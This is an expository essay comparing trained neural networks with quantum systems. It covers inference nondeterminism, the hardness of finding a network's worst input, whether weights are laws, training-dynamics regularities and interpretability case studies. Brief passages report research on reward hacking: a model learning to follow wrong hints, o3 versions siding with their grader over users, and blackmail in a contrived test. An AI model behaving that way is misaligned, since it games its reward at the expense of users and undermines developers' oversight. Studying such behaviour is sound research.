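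All this assumes that running the same weights on the same input gives the same result. In practice it often does not.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result.

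Language models commonly use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so adding 1 gives 1.0078125. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, but the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order.

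One activation in a large model is a sum of thousands of products, which a GPU divides among many small processors. Thinking Machines found that the order in which these processors finish does not cause varying results in an ordinary forward pass, though its unpredictability is a common explanation for them. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

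The same request can give different results because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for that number of requests. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order. Cankaya confirmed that results repeat bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, whatever the other requests contain. Some software for models with compressed weights was an exception because it adds numbers in the order they arrive. Switching one such model to different software made its results repeatable.

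A rounding difference can change which token the program picks when two tokens have nearly the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the program picks a different token, every later pass starts from a different text.

Chatbots' answers also vary by design, because they pick tokens at random according to the tokens' probabilities. The random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, so this variation is easy to repeat. It is also easy to switch off by always taking the most likely token, a setting known as temperature zero.

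Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. The answers first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the software that does the sums with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

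Such differences can affect test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for a 7-billion-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so this is just under three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. Long answers increase the variation because they contain more near-ties, and one early change can alter all the reasoning that follows.

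### Removing the differences

In 32-bit arithmetic, the 9.15 points fell to zero, but the runs took about twice the memory and time. On the larger problem set, 2.2% of the answers still diverged, compared with over 90% in bfloat16.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest token scores at 2.6 million points in generated text. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of these points, which makes the leading token at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. It was below 0.001 at about 0.01% of them. Ten times more precision therefore gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, but there is "no safe precision short of exactness".

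Cooper and colleagues therefore rewrote the linear layers, which multiply activations by weights and account for most of the arithmetic in a forward pass. They made the order of the additions depend only on the dimensions of the multiplication, so it is the same on every GPU. They also used basic operations that follow a published standard instead of the GPUs' specialized matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations. Across seven test multiplications, three types of GPU (A100, L40S and H100) produced identical bits.

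Cooper and colleagues then tested three complete models on four sets of problems. With ordinary 16-bit software, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set got different answers on at least two of the GPU types. With the new linear layers, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set had no differences. The twelfth had one changed token, which did not affect the final answer. The change came from the attention step on the H100, which they had not rewritten.

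Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the "deterministic" modes of two widely used serving programs. Some settings passed every test on one model, but all of them failed some tests on another, for instance when the program processed a long prompt in pieces. Their own program gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also have a computer-checked proof that its scores depend only on the text so far, given fixed weights, hardware and software. The proof assumes that the GPU and its compiler work as expected. It doesn't show that the program runs the intended model correctly, because a program that always returned zeros would also be perfectly repeatable, as Qin and colleagues point out.

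Making runs repeatable slows them somewhat. In the timing test by Thinking Machines, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. But that software was not well optimized, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes order-preserving software for both training and use with minimal overhead. These remedies are for text models, and according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), nobody is known to have evaluated an equivalent for models that turn text into images.

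Rounding errors are also predictable. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers compared from a model's attention step. Repeating someone else's run requires the weights, the GPU type, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size.

So engineers can remove variation caused by server load, batch size or hardware. Rounding remains, and it makes the computation differ from the same network run in ideal arithmetic with unlimited digits, but nobody uses that ideal network. The rounded computation is the real system, and a complete description of it includes the weights, the number format and the order of the sums. Errors in chemists' approximations are harder to detect, as the calculations on cytochrome P450 showed.

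### A fairer comparison

Comparing a forward pass with finding a ground state is unfairly favorable to the network, because the two are different kinds of task. A forward pass starts from a given input and applies known steps in order. The nearest quantum task is to start from a given wave function and use the time-dependent Schrödinger equation to calculate its later state. Chan treats this as a separate problem from finding stationary states, and it matters for questions such as how electrons move through a material or respond to a laser.

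Following a quantum state through time is also hard for ordinary (classical) computers. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey, describes the task for systems of spins as BQP-complete, where BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve quickly with a small chance of error. Cubitt (2023), in *Dissipative ground state preparation and the Dissipative Quantum Eigensolver*, writes that every known general classical method needs exponential resources. *On the Computational Complexity of Schrödinger Operators* (2024) extends the hardness result to particles moving in space, even when the forces act only between pairs of particles. A fast classical method would let classical computers solve every problem in BQP quickly, which most experts doubt is possible but nobody has ruled out.

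Running a language model takes less computation than simulating a quantum system because the model's state at any moment is much smaller. In the 8-billion-weight model, each layer passes 4,096 numbers per token to the next, whereas a general wave function for the 76-orbital model of the FeMo-cofactor takes about 10³⁶ numbers to describe.

Chan argues that entanglement in chemical matter is limited in time as well as in distance, so the weak entanglement that makes many ground states easier to find also helps in following a state through time. A large, reliable quantum computer would also remove the exponential growth in the computation needed to follow a state through time, but it would not do so for finding ground states in general.

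### Searching for the worst input

Finding the input that produces a neural network's worst behaviour is comparable to finding a ground state. Checking one input is easy because a forward pass takes little compute, but finding the worst input still requires a search.

The same thing happens in classical physics. Suppose a grid of 100 spins, each pointing up or down, has an energy for each of its 180 neighbouring pairs and one for the direction of each spin. Calculating the total energy of one arrangement means adding 280 numbers. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, arrangements, and finding the lowest energy on such grids is NP-hard in general.

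Cubitt gives the standard argument that problems of this kind are hard. Take a logic puzzle with many conditions such as "*x* is 1, or *y* is 1, or *z* is 0", where each variable is 0 or 1. A physicist can design a system in which every broken condition adds one unit of energy. The lowest energy is then zero if the puzzle has a solution and at least one if it does not, so a fast method for finding ground states would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method for these puzzles exists.

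A small neural network can encode the same puzzle. The condition above fails only when *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is 1. A ReLU neuron with weights of −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0 computes

*a = ReLU(z − x − y)*

which is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron for each condition, an output neuron can add up their activations to count the broken conditions. If an output of 0 is the behaviour a tester fears, finding an input that triggers it means solving the puzzle. Anyone can read all the weights in this network and run it almost for free, and neither helps much with a large enough puzzle.

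This network is artificial, like the orbitals in O'Gorman and colleagues' proof, and the argument covers only the worst case. It doesn't show that the search is hard for a trained language model, where good guesses and gradients may help. But unless all these puzzles have fast solutions, no method can quickly find the worst input of every network using only readable weights and runs that take little compute.

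The network's problem is easier than the chemist's in one respect. An ordinary computer can check a proposed input by running the forward passes for one answer, provided the tester has a reliable way to score the behaviour, whereas checking a general quantum state takes a quantum computer. The network's problem is harder in another respect. Most molecules settle into their ground state on their own, so an experiment can show that state's properties even when nobody can calculate them. Nothing comparable brings a network to its worst input during testing, so that input may go untried among a vast number of prompts until someone finds it by accident or by searching for it.

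### What is not in the weights

Many language models now work as agents: they run programs, open websites and exchange messages with people. Each result becomes part of the text for the next forward pass. With *h* for the text so far, one turn of an agent's work looks like this:

*output = F(weights, h)*, then *new h = h + output + reply*

A researcher who has the weights can compute *F* exactly, but the weights don't determine the reply, which comes from a website, a program or a person. The proof by Qin and colleagues has the same limit, since it guarantees identical scores only for identical text, and in a coding session that text includes the results of the agent's tools.

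Even a very small outside input can change a model's answers. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for one of their models inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, otherwise identical prompts contained different dates, and this alone changed the answers to up to 37.6% of the problems. They fixed the date for all their reported tests.

Researchers can replay an agent's session exactly if someone recorded every reply the agent received. Once they change something, the recording is no longer enough. Suppose an agent booked a flight, and researchers want to know what it would have done if it had first asked the customer about the price. They can compute the agent's question, but the customer never answered it, so they have to ask a real person or invent a reply. A test with invented websites and customers is a simulation, and it can be wrong about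 the real surroundings, much as the FeMo-cofactor model can be wrong about the protein around the cluster.

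## A Go-playing network: why weights are a learned state and not a law

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its engineers could explain line by line how they had trained its neural networks, but not how the trained networks rated one move above another. Lillicrap, who helped build AlphaGo, and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that this is the usual situation. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, and a few screens of code define one that can learn Go. Students can follow this code in a course. After training, though, the network's knowledge is in millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network works.

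### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Lillicrap and Kording say the difficulty depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, they estimate about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, from 800 moves with 100 options each. Knowledge that excludes half of these games hardly helps, because narrowing them to one would take about 5,300 such halvings. Writers of Go books have long tried to reduce good play to a short list of rules, mostly without success.

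The number of possible games can't be the whole explanation, though. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps, and large heaps allow an enormous number of games. Yet one rule gives perfect play: write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of ones in every column. The evidence that Go is different is that nobody has found such a rule for it.

The rules of Go fit on a page and describe the game completely. They determine the best move in every position, and a computer could in principle find it by examining every continuation, but no computer could ever finish the search. Go players are therefore in much the same position as Dirac's chemists, who knew the laws but could not work out their consequences. The weights of a trained Go network store an approximate answer to which move is best.

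For most other tasks, Lillicrap and Kording argue, the bulk of the information comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No short rule generates these facts, so a network must store them to use them. As of 2019, researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still could not understand the smaller networks.

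This argument fits language models better than it fits Go. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its weights follow from the rules of Go, a training program, some random starting numbers and a lot of computation, which is a shorter recipe than a language model's. But repeating the recipe only produces the weights again, without explaining why the network rates one move above another.

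### What makes something a law

Philosophers disagree about what separates a law of nature from a statement that just happens to be true. A standard example compares the statement that no sphere of solid gold is more than a mile wide with the same statement about uranium-235. Both are presumably true. The one about gold is an accident, since nobody has ever piled up enough of it. The one about uranium looks like a law, because the sphere would explode long before it reached that size.

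David Lewis, an American philosopher, gave an influential account of the difference in *Counterfactuals* (1973) and later papers. He compares all systems of true statements about the world by their simplicity and their strength, meaning how much they imply. A list of every fact is as strong as possible but very long, while "Something exists" is simple but implies almost nothing. The laws are the general statements in the system that best balances the two. The statement about uranium follows from nuclear physics, which the best system would surely contain. Adding the statement about gold would lengthen the system and add very little strength.

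Other philosophers, such as David Armstrong, think a law is a real connection between properties that makes things happen as they do, not just a good summary of what happens. The Schrödinger equation is a law on either view. Lewis's view is more useful here because people can apply it to a network.

People usually expect a law to be general, compact and impossible to change. A Go network's weights are general only in a limited sense. They determine the network's output for every possible input position, just as a molecule's Hamiltonian covers every state of that molecule, but they describe only that one network.

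Weights do worse on compactness. The Schrödinger equation takes one line, while a model's 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Lewis's test could still be applied to a tiny world that contained only one network's forward passes. For the small "exclusive or" network, the best description would be the sentence "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1", which implies as much as the nine weights and is much simpler. If no such sentence exists for a Go network, the best description of its world is the architecture plus the full list of weights, and that world would have hardly any laws beyond the arithmetic of the architecture.

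Lewis noticed that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Someone could invent a word, F, that applies to exactly the things in our world, and "everything is F" would then be a very short system that implied every truth. Lewis therefore allowed only words for what he called natural properties, such as mass and charge. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem, because they don't know which vocabulary is natural for a network. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a good intermediate language would let a programmer write a strong Go network directly, without training it. This is a demanding test, and nobody has a language that passes it.

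The weights also don't qualify as a law because they can be changed. The learning rule changes them at every training step, and a developer can start training again at any time.

### What carries over, and what people can change

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the architecture, learning rule and loss are far more useful than the weights for building or altering a network.

Simon and colleagues give an example of knowledge that carries over from one network to another. The best learning rate for a standard network falls as the network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at every size, which is very expensive for large models. The maximal update parameterization scales the initial weights and learning rates according to width, so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Engineers can then find that setting on a small network and use it on a large one without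 reading either network's weights.

Because weights are not permanent, a developer who dislikes a model's behaviour can retrain the model, whereas a chemist who dislikes the outcome of a reaction cannot alter quantum mechanics. Behaviour can also change quickly when nobody intends it to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) reports such a change in a language model of half a billion weights trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the learning rule makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

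The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. In separate runs, the training hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. They then tested each trained model on 512 other questions with wrong hints, checking whether its answer changed to match when they changed the wrong hint. The models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

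This makes sense given the reward. With four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, while following hints that are right half the time does twice as well. For a small model that is bad at arithmetic, following the hint is an easier way to earn reward than working out the answer. Only 1,600 questions were needed to produce a model unsuitable for arithmetic.

### Laws of the training process

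Simon and colleagues can accept all of this and still hold that deep learning has laws. They locate those laws in the training process, whose equations are explicit and in which researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss. A sympathetic response to their paper, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, goes further and says that in deep learning "we already know the fundamental laws". Physicists found Newton's mechanics long before the more general theory of relativity, whereas deep learning researchers started with the exact rule.

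A learning rule can be very short. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) presents a digital creature with four neurons that is meant to steer towards light. Its wiring is set by three numbers, which the program changes slightly at random before each trial. If the trial goes better than earlier ones, the program moves the numbers further in the same direction. If it goes worse, the program moves them the other way. The same rule would produce different numbers if the creature were rewarded for being in the dark.

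Engineers choose a learning rule, so it is not a law of nature either. Simon and colleagues are after regularities that hold across many choices of rule, architecture and data. Some of these follow from the equations. The freedom to double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weight out of it is a symmetry, and it implies a conservation law, much as the conservation of energy follows from the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time. If the training steps are infinitely small, this quantity never changes:

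*sum of the squares of the incoming weights and the bias − square of the outgoing weight*

In the "exclusive or" network, this holds approximately for steps of ordinary size. Suppose neuron B has incoming weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of −1 instead of the correct −2. The quantity is 3 − 1 = 2. If all the weights can move, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes B's four numbers to 1.1, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.1, and the quantity becomes 2.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, it becomes 2.0002. The law holds whether the data are teaching the network "or", "and" or "exclusive or", so knowing it doesn't help predict which of them the network will learn.

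Researchers have found other regularities by measurement, including one in sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves upwards in its most curved direction as the weights move. When researchers train a typical network by plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, the sharpness rises for a while and then stays near 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate. A single weight *w* with the loss ½*sw*² shows where this number comes from. Its sharpness is *s* and its gradient is *sw*, so each step multiplies *w* by 1 − *ηs*. With *η* = 0.1, the limit 2/*η* is 20. At a sharpness of 19 the multiplier is −0.9, so *w* swings back and forth across zero by less each time, while at 21 it is −1.1 and the swings grow. In a real network, the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists can predict this part closely, but Simon and colleagues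 write that they still lack a quantitative explanation of the initial rise in realistic networks.

The best-known regularities are scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, given enough data and training, a language model's loss *L* falls with its number of weights *N* as

*L ∝ N*^(−0.076)

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss 5% lower, 1.9, to about 15%. Similar power laws hold for the amounts of data and computation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

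Reinforcement learning may be regular too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the weights before and after such training, across eight models and seven algorithms. A very simple part of the change to each table of weights recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. In this part, the change to each weight is one number for its row times one number for its column. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, that means 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This part also changes steadily during training, so researchers can use an early stretch to estimate where it will end up.

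These are much better candidates for laws than the weights are. They are short, they apply to many networks, and several make predictions that an experiment could refute.

### What an average leaves open

Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse averages, and loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. Suppose two models each have a loss of about 2 and differ only on one token in a million, where one model's loss is higher by 1. Their average losses then differ by one millionth. A scaling law that predicted loss to within 1% would be a great success, but it would not distinguish the two models, even if that one token decided whether an agent deleted a customer's files.

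Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They leave a model's goals to what they call psychology, which is even farther from their theory than interpretability is. They hope to help with safety indirectly, by giving interpretability researchers firmer foundations. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response, argues that the theory offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous way to audit one. It also finds few practical uses for the theory so far, other than the rules for scaling learning rates and initial weights.

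Others are trying to bring mathematics to the behaviour of particular models. Soubki and colleagues derived an exact equation for how the average level of any trait changes in one training step. If *s* is 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the others, and *ω* is how many times more likely an answer becomes after the step, then

*change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)*

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise together. Suppose a model follows the hint in 40% of its answers, and one update makes each of those answers 1.3 times as likely. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.12, so the model now follows the hint 52% of the time. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. A second term covers cases where the score of a given answer itself changes, as it can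 when *s* measures something inside the model.

The equation holds for every model, trait and learning rule because it is close to bookkeeping. Calculating *ω* requires knowing how likely the answers are after the update, which Soubki and colleagues found by running the updated model. In Lewis's terms, the equation is very simple but not very strong. It is useful because it shows that a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

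To find out what a model is aiming at, researchers still test it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about what its grader wants. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. OpenAI had the equations of this training run, but it still took an experiment to find that later versions sided more with the grader.

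Having the training data doesn't settle such questions either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes attempts at Google DeepMind to remove unwanted behaviours by filtering the example answers used in fine-tuning, which another model, the teacher, had written. The behaviours included confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which features of them, pass the behaviours on. They could read every example and knew the learning rule, but they had no way to work out the consequences of training on those examples.

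### Billions of weights and 10²³ molecules

Physicists cannot track the 10²³ or so molecules in a container of gas, but they can predict its pressure from three quantities:

*P = nRT/V*

Here *n* is the amount of gas, *T* its temperature, *V* its volume and *R* a constant. Some people conclude that billions of weights need not prevent researchers from understanding a network, just as 10²³ molecules don't prevent them from understanding a gas. This is a sound reply to the complaint that a model contains too many numbers, but it doesn't show that networks have useful quantities like pressure and temperature.

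Gases have compact summaries, such as pressure, because their molecules are interchangeable. Pressure depends on the molecules' average energy of motion, so swapping the velocities of two identical molecules doesn't change it. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison between brains and gases because every brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of everything since birth, whereas gas atoms are all alike and soon lose the effects of their past. They also argue that no compact summary of a brain could perform the brain's tasks, because the world it deals with has no compact summary either.

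The same objection applies to trained networks. In the "exclusive or" network, neuron A has a bias of 0 and neuron B a bias of −1. Swapping them changes the outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, −2, −2, −3, even though the average bias stays the same.

Exchanging the whole neurons, along with all their connections, has no effect. Simon and colleagues describe how this lets theorists ignore individual neurons in the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer and follow only the distribution of weights across the population, as physicists do with molecular velocities. But when such a network learns features, groups of its neurons specialize in different patterns in the data. Whereas temperature alone determines the distribution of speeds for a given kind of molecule in a gas at rest, the distribution of weights in a trained network depends on what the network has learned and may be as complicated as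 the data.

A single weight can also matter far more than any single molecule. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model with about seven billion weights could no longer produce meaningful text, and did about as well as guessing on tests, after they set one particular weight to zero. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did much less harm.

This doesn't make networks sensitive to every small disturbance. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 20, moving the weights a total distance of 0.01 from a minimum raises the loss by at most about ½ × 20 × 0.01² = 0.001. Setting an important weight to zero moves them much further. A small average change in loss can also include a large change on a few inputs, so the calculation is much stronger evidence that a model's general competence will survive a small disturbance than that its rare behaviour will.

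If the parts of a network have separate jobs, the network is less like a gas and should be easier to interpret. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and judged that about 90% had one main job, while 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Many researchers had expected far more mixing. Africa treats the wider conclusion, that neurons are a good unit for understanding a whole network, as a working hypothesis.

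There is also evidence that different networks learn similar things. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They also cite a comparison in which the internal representations of language models became more like those of image models as the language models improved. Researchers have found similar representations in networks trained on different sets of photographs, and can sometimes match individual neurons from one network to another.

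However, networks can share features and still have different aims. Soubki and colleagues' runs started from the same model and used the same kind of arithmetic questions and the same reward. Only the accuracy of the hints differed, and that determined whether the model ended up following almost every wrong hint.

A reader's comment on *Quick Paper Review* improves the gas comparison by adding fracture. Gas-like behaviour is very general and hardly depends on the details, but the strength at which a material fractures can depend on the particular sample. A model's average loss seems to be the general kind of property, while its behaviour on rare inputs may be more like fracture. Engineers who know an alloy's average strength still inspect individual aircraft parts for cracks.

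*Physics of RL* states that alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, could become an exact science only if most details of training have little effect on the result and a few large-scale quantities determine it. Its proposed candidates include how quickly a model improves at a strategy and how well the strategy transfers between tasks. In the post's simplified model, training on more varied tasks makes it more likely that an AI model comes to reason about how to get reward. If such reasoning is rarer at the start, more variety makes up for it, and the trade-off follows a power law. The simplified model rests on strong assumptions that its author calls unrealistic, and future experiments would have to test whether the proposed quantities are the right ones.

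## A small arithmetic network: what reading and changing every part can show

Someone who receives a single electron in an unknown spin state has no way to find out what the state is. It is a combination of two basic states, up and down:

*ψ = α × (up) + β × (down)*

Measuring the spin gives "up" with probability |α|² and "down" with probability |β|². Afterwards the electron is in the measured state, and the original α and β are lost. A measurement leaves the state unchanged only in special cases, such as when the electron was already fully up.

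Making many copies first and measuring each one would get around this, but William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns (up) into (up, up) and (down) into (down, down). Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn a sum of states into the sum of the corresponding outputs. From 0.71 × (up) + 0.71 × (down), it therefore makes

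*0.71 × (up, up) + 0.71 × (down, down)*

Two electrons in this state always agree when someone measures whether they are up or down. Two real copies would disagree half the time.

Chemists work around the problem by preparing many molecules in the same way and measuring averages. They can also alter the molecules, for example by replacing hydrogen with the heavier deuterium or changing one amino acid in an enzyme. But they cannot switch off the repulsion between two particular electrons in a real molecule to see what effect it has.

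A researcher with a network's weights can cut the connection between two neurons with a line of code. They can also copy the network, pause or rewind a forward pass at any layer, and read the activations without disturbing them.

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed six such advantages over people who study brains:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise.
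- They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring diagram.
- Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, which leaves few distinct neurons to study. Olah counted about 1,000 in the early layers of one network, against 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain.
- Researchers can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, which shows what the neuron responds to.
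- They can switch off neurons, set them to any value or edit single weights.
- Everyone can study exactly the same network, so one group's findings about a neuron are useful to all the others.

Being able to change a network matters as much as being able to read it. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene.

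### Addition on a circle

The best-known case of researchers reading an algorithm out of trained weights is a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113. It gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one attention layer and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually answered almost all the other pairs correctly.

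Nobody told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as someone works out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For a modulus *P* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle

*w × a*, where *w = 360° × k / P*

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. It combines them using a school formula:

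*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

A matching formula gives the sine. The last layer then scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.

A smaller modulus makes this easy to follow. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With *k* = 1, each step is 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. These are the scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added:

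| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, but adding the second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, because with a single frequency the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong one about 2.6.

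Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares this kind of work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights are the program and the architecture is the machine that runs it. In the addition network, the first clue was that the weights representing the input numbers rose and fell in regular waves. The final scores did too, and a sum of five cosines reproduced 95% of their variation.

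Nanda and colleagues then found that removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed all the others at once, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies had been making the predictions slightly worse. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by 3%, but accuracy didn't change. Finally, they blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the scores. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

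The resulting explanation is far shorter than the list of weights, a person can follow it, and it covers every possible input.

It also revealed gradual learning that the network's answers did not show. Early in training, the network memorized the training pairs and did badly on the rest. From about step 1,400 to step 9,400, its loss on the other pairs hardly moved, and then it dropped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from this period using only the five frequencies, and found that the trigonometric method had been forming all along. But they knew which frequencies to test only because they had studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

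*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same arithmetic in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. But according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention can learn modular addition by an algorithm that doesn't rely on these trigonometric formulas. So researchers can't tell which algorithm a network uses just from knowing the task and seeing perfect answers.

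### Copying one activation from another run

Few parts of a language model are as regular as this, so researchers often start by finding out which parts matter for one behaviour. The standard technique is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three forward passes. A pair of prompts used by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, shows how it works:

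1. Run the model on "The king from Paris said that" and record how much higher "he" scores than "she" as the next word.
2. Run it on the same sentence with "queen" and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but at one chosen layer replace the activations for "king" with the saved ones for "queen". Let the rest of the pass continue and compare the two scores again.

If "she" now scores higher, the later layers were using those activations to choose the pronoun. Putting an activation from the altered sentence into the original run tests whether a part is necessary, and doing the reverse tests whether it is sufficient.

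The "exclusive or" network is small enough to do this by hand. In the first run, with the input 1, 1, neuron A's activation is 2, neuron B's is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. In the second run, with the input 0, 1, the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. Copying only B's activation from the second run into the first gives 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. Copying only A's gives 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, and copying both gives 1, the second run's output. Each neuron affects the output, but neither alone accounts for the difference between the two runs' results.

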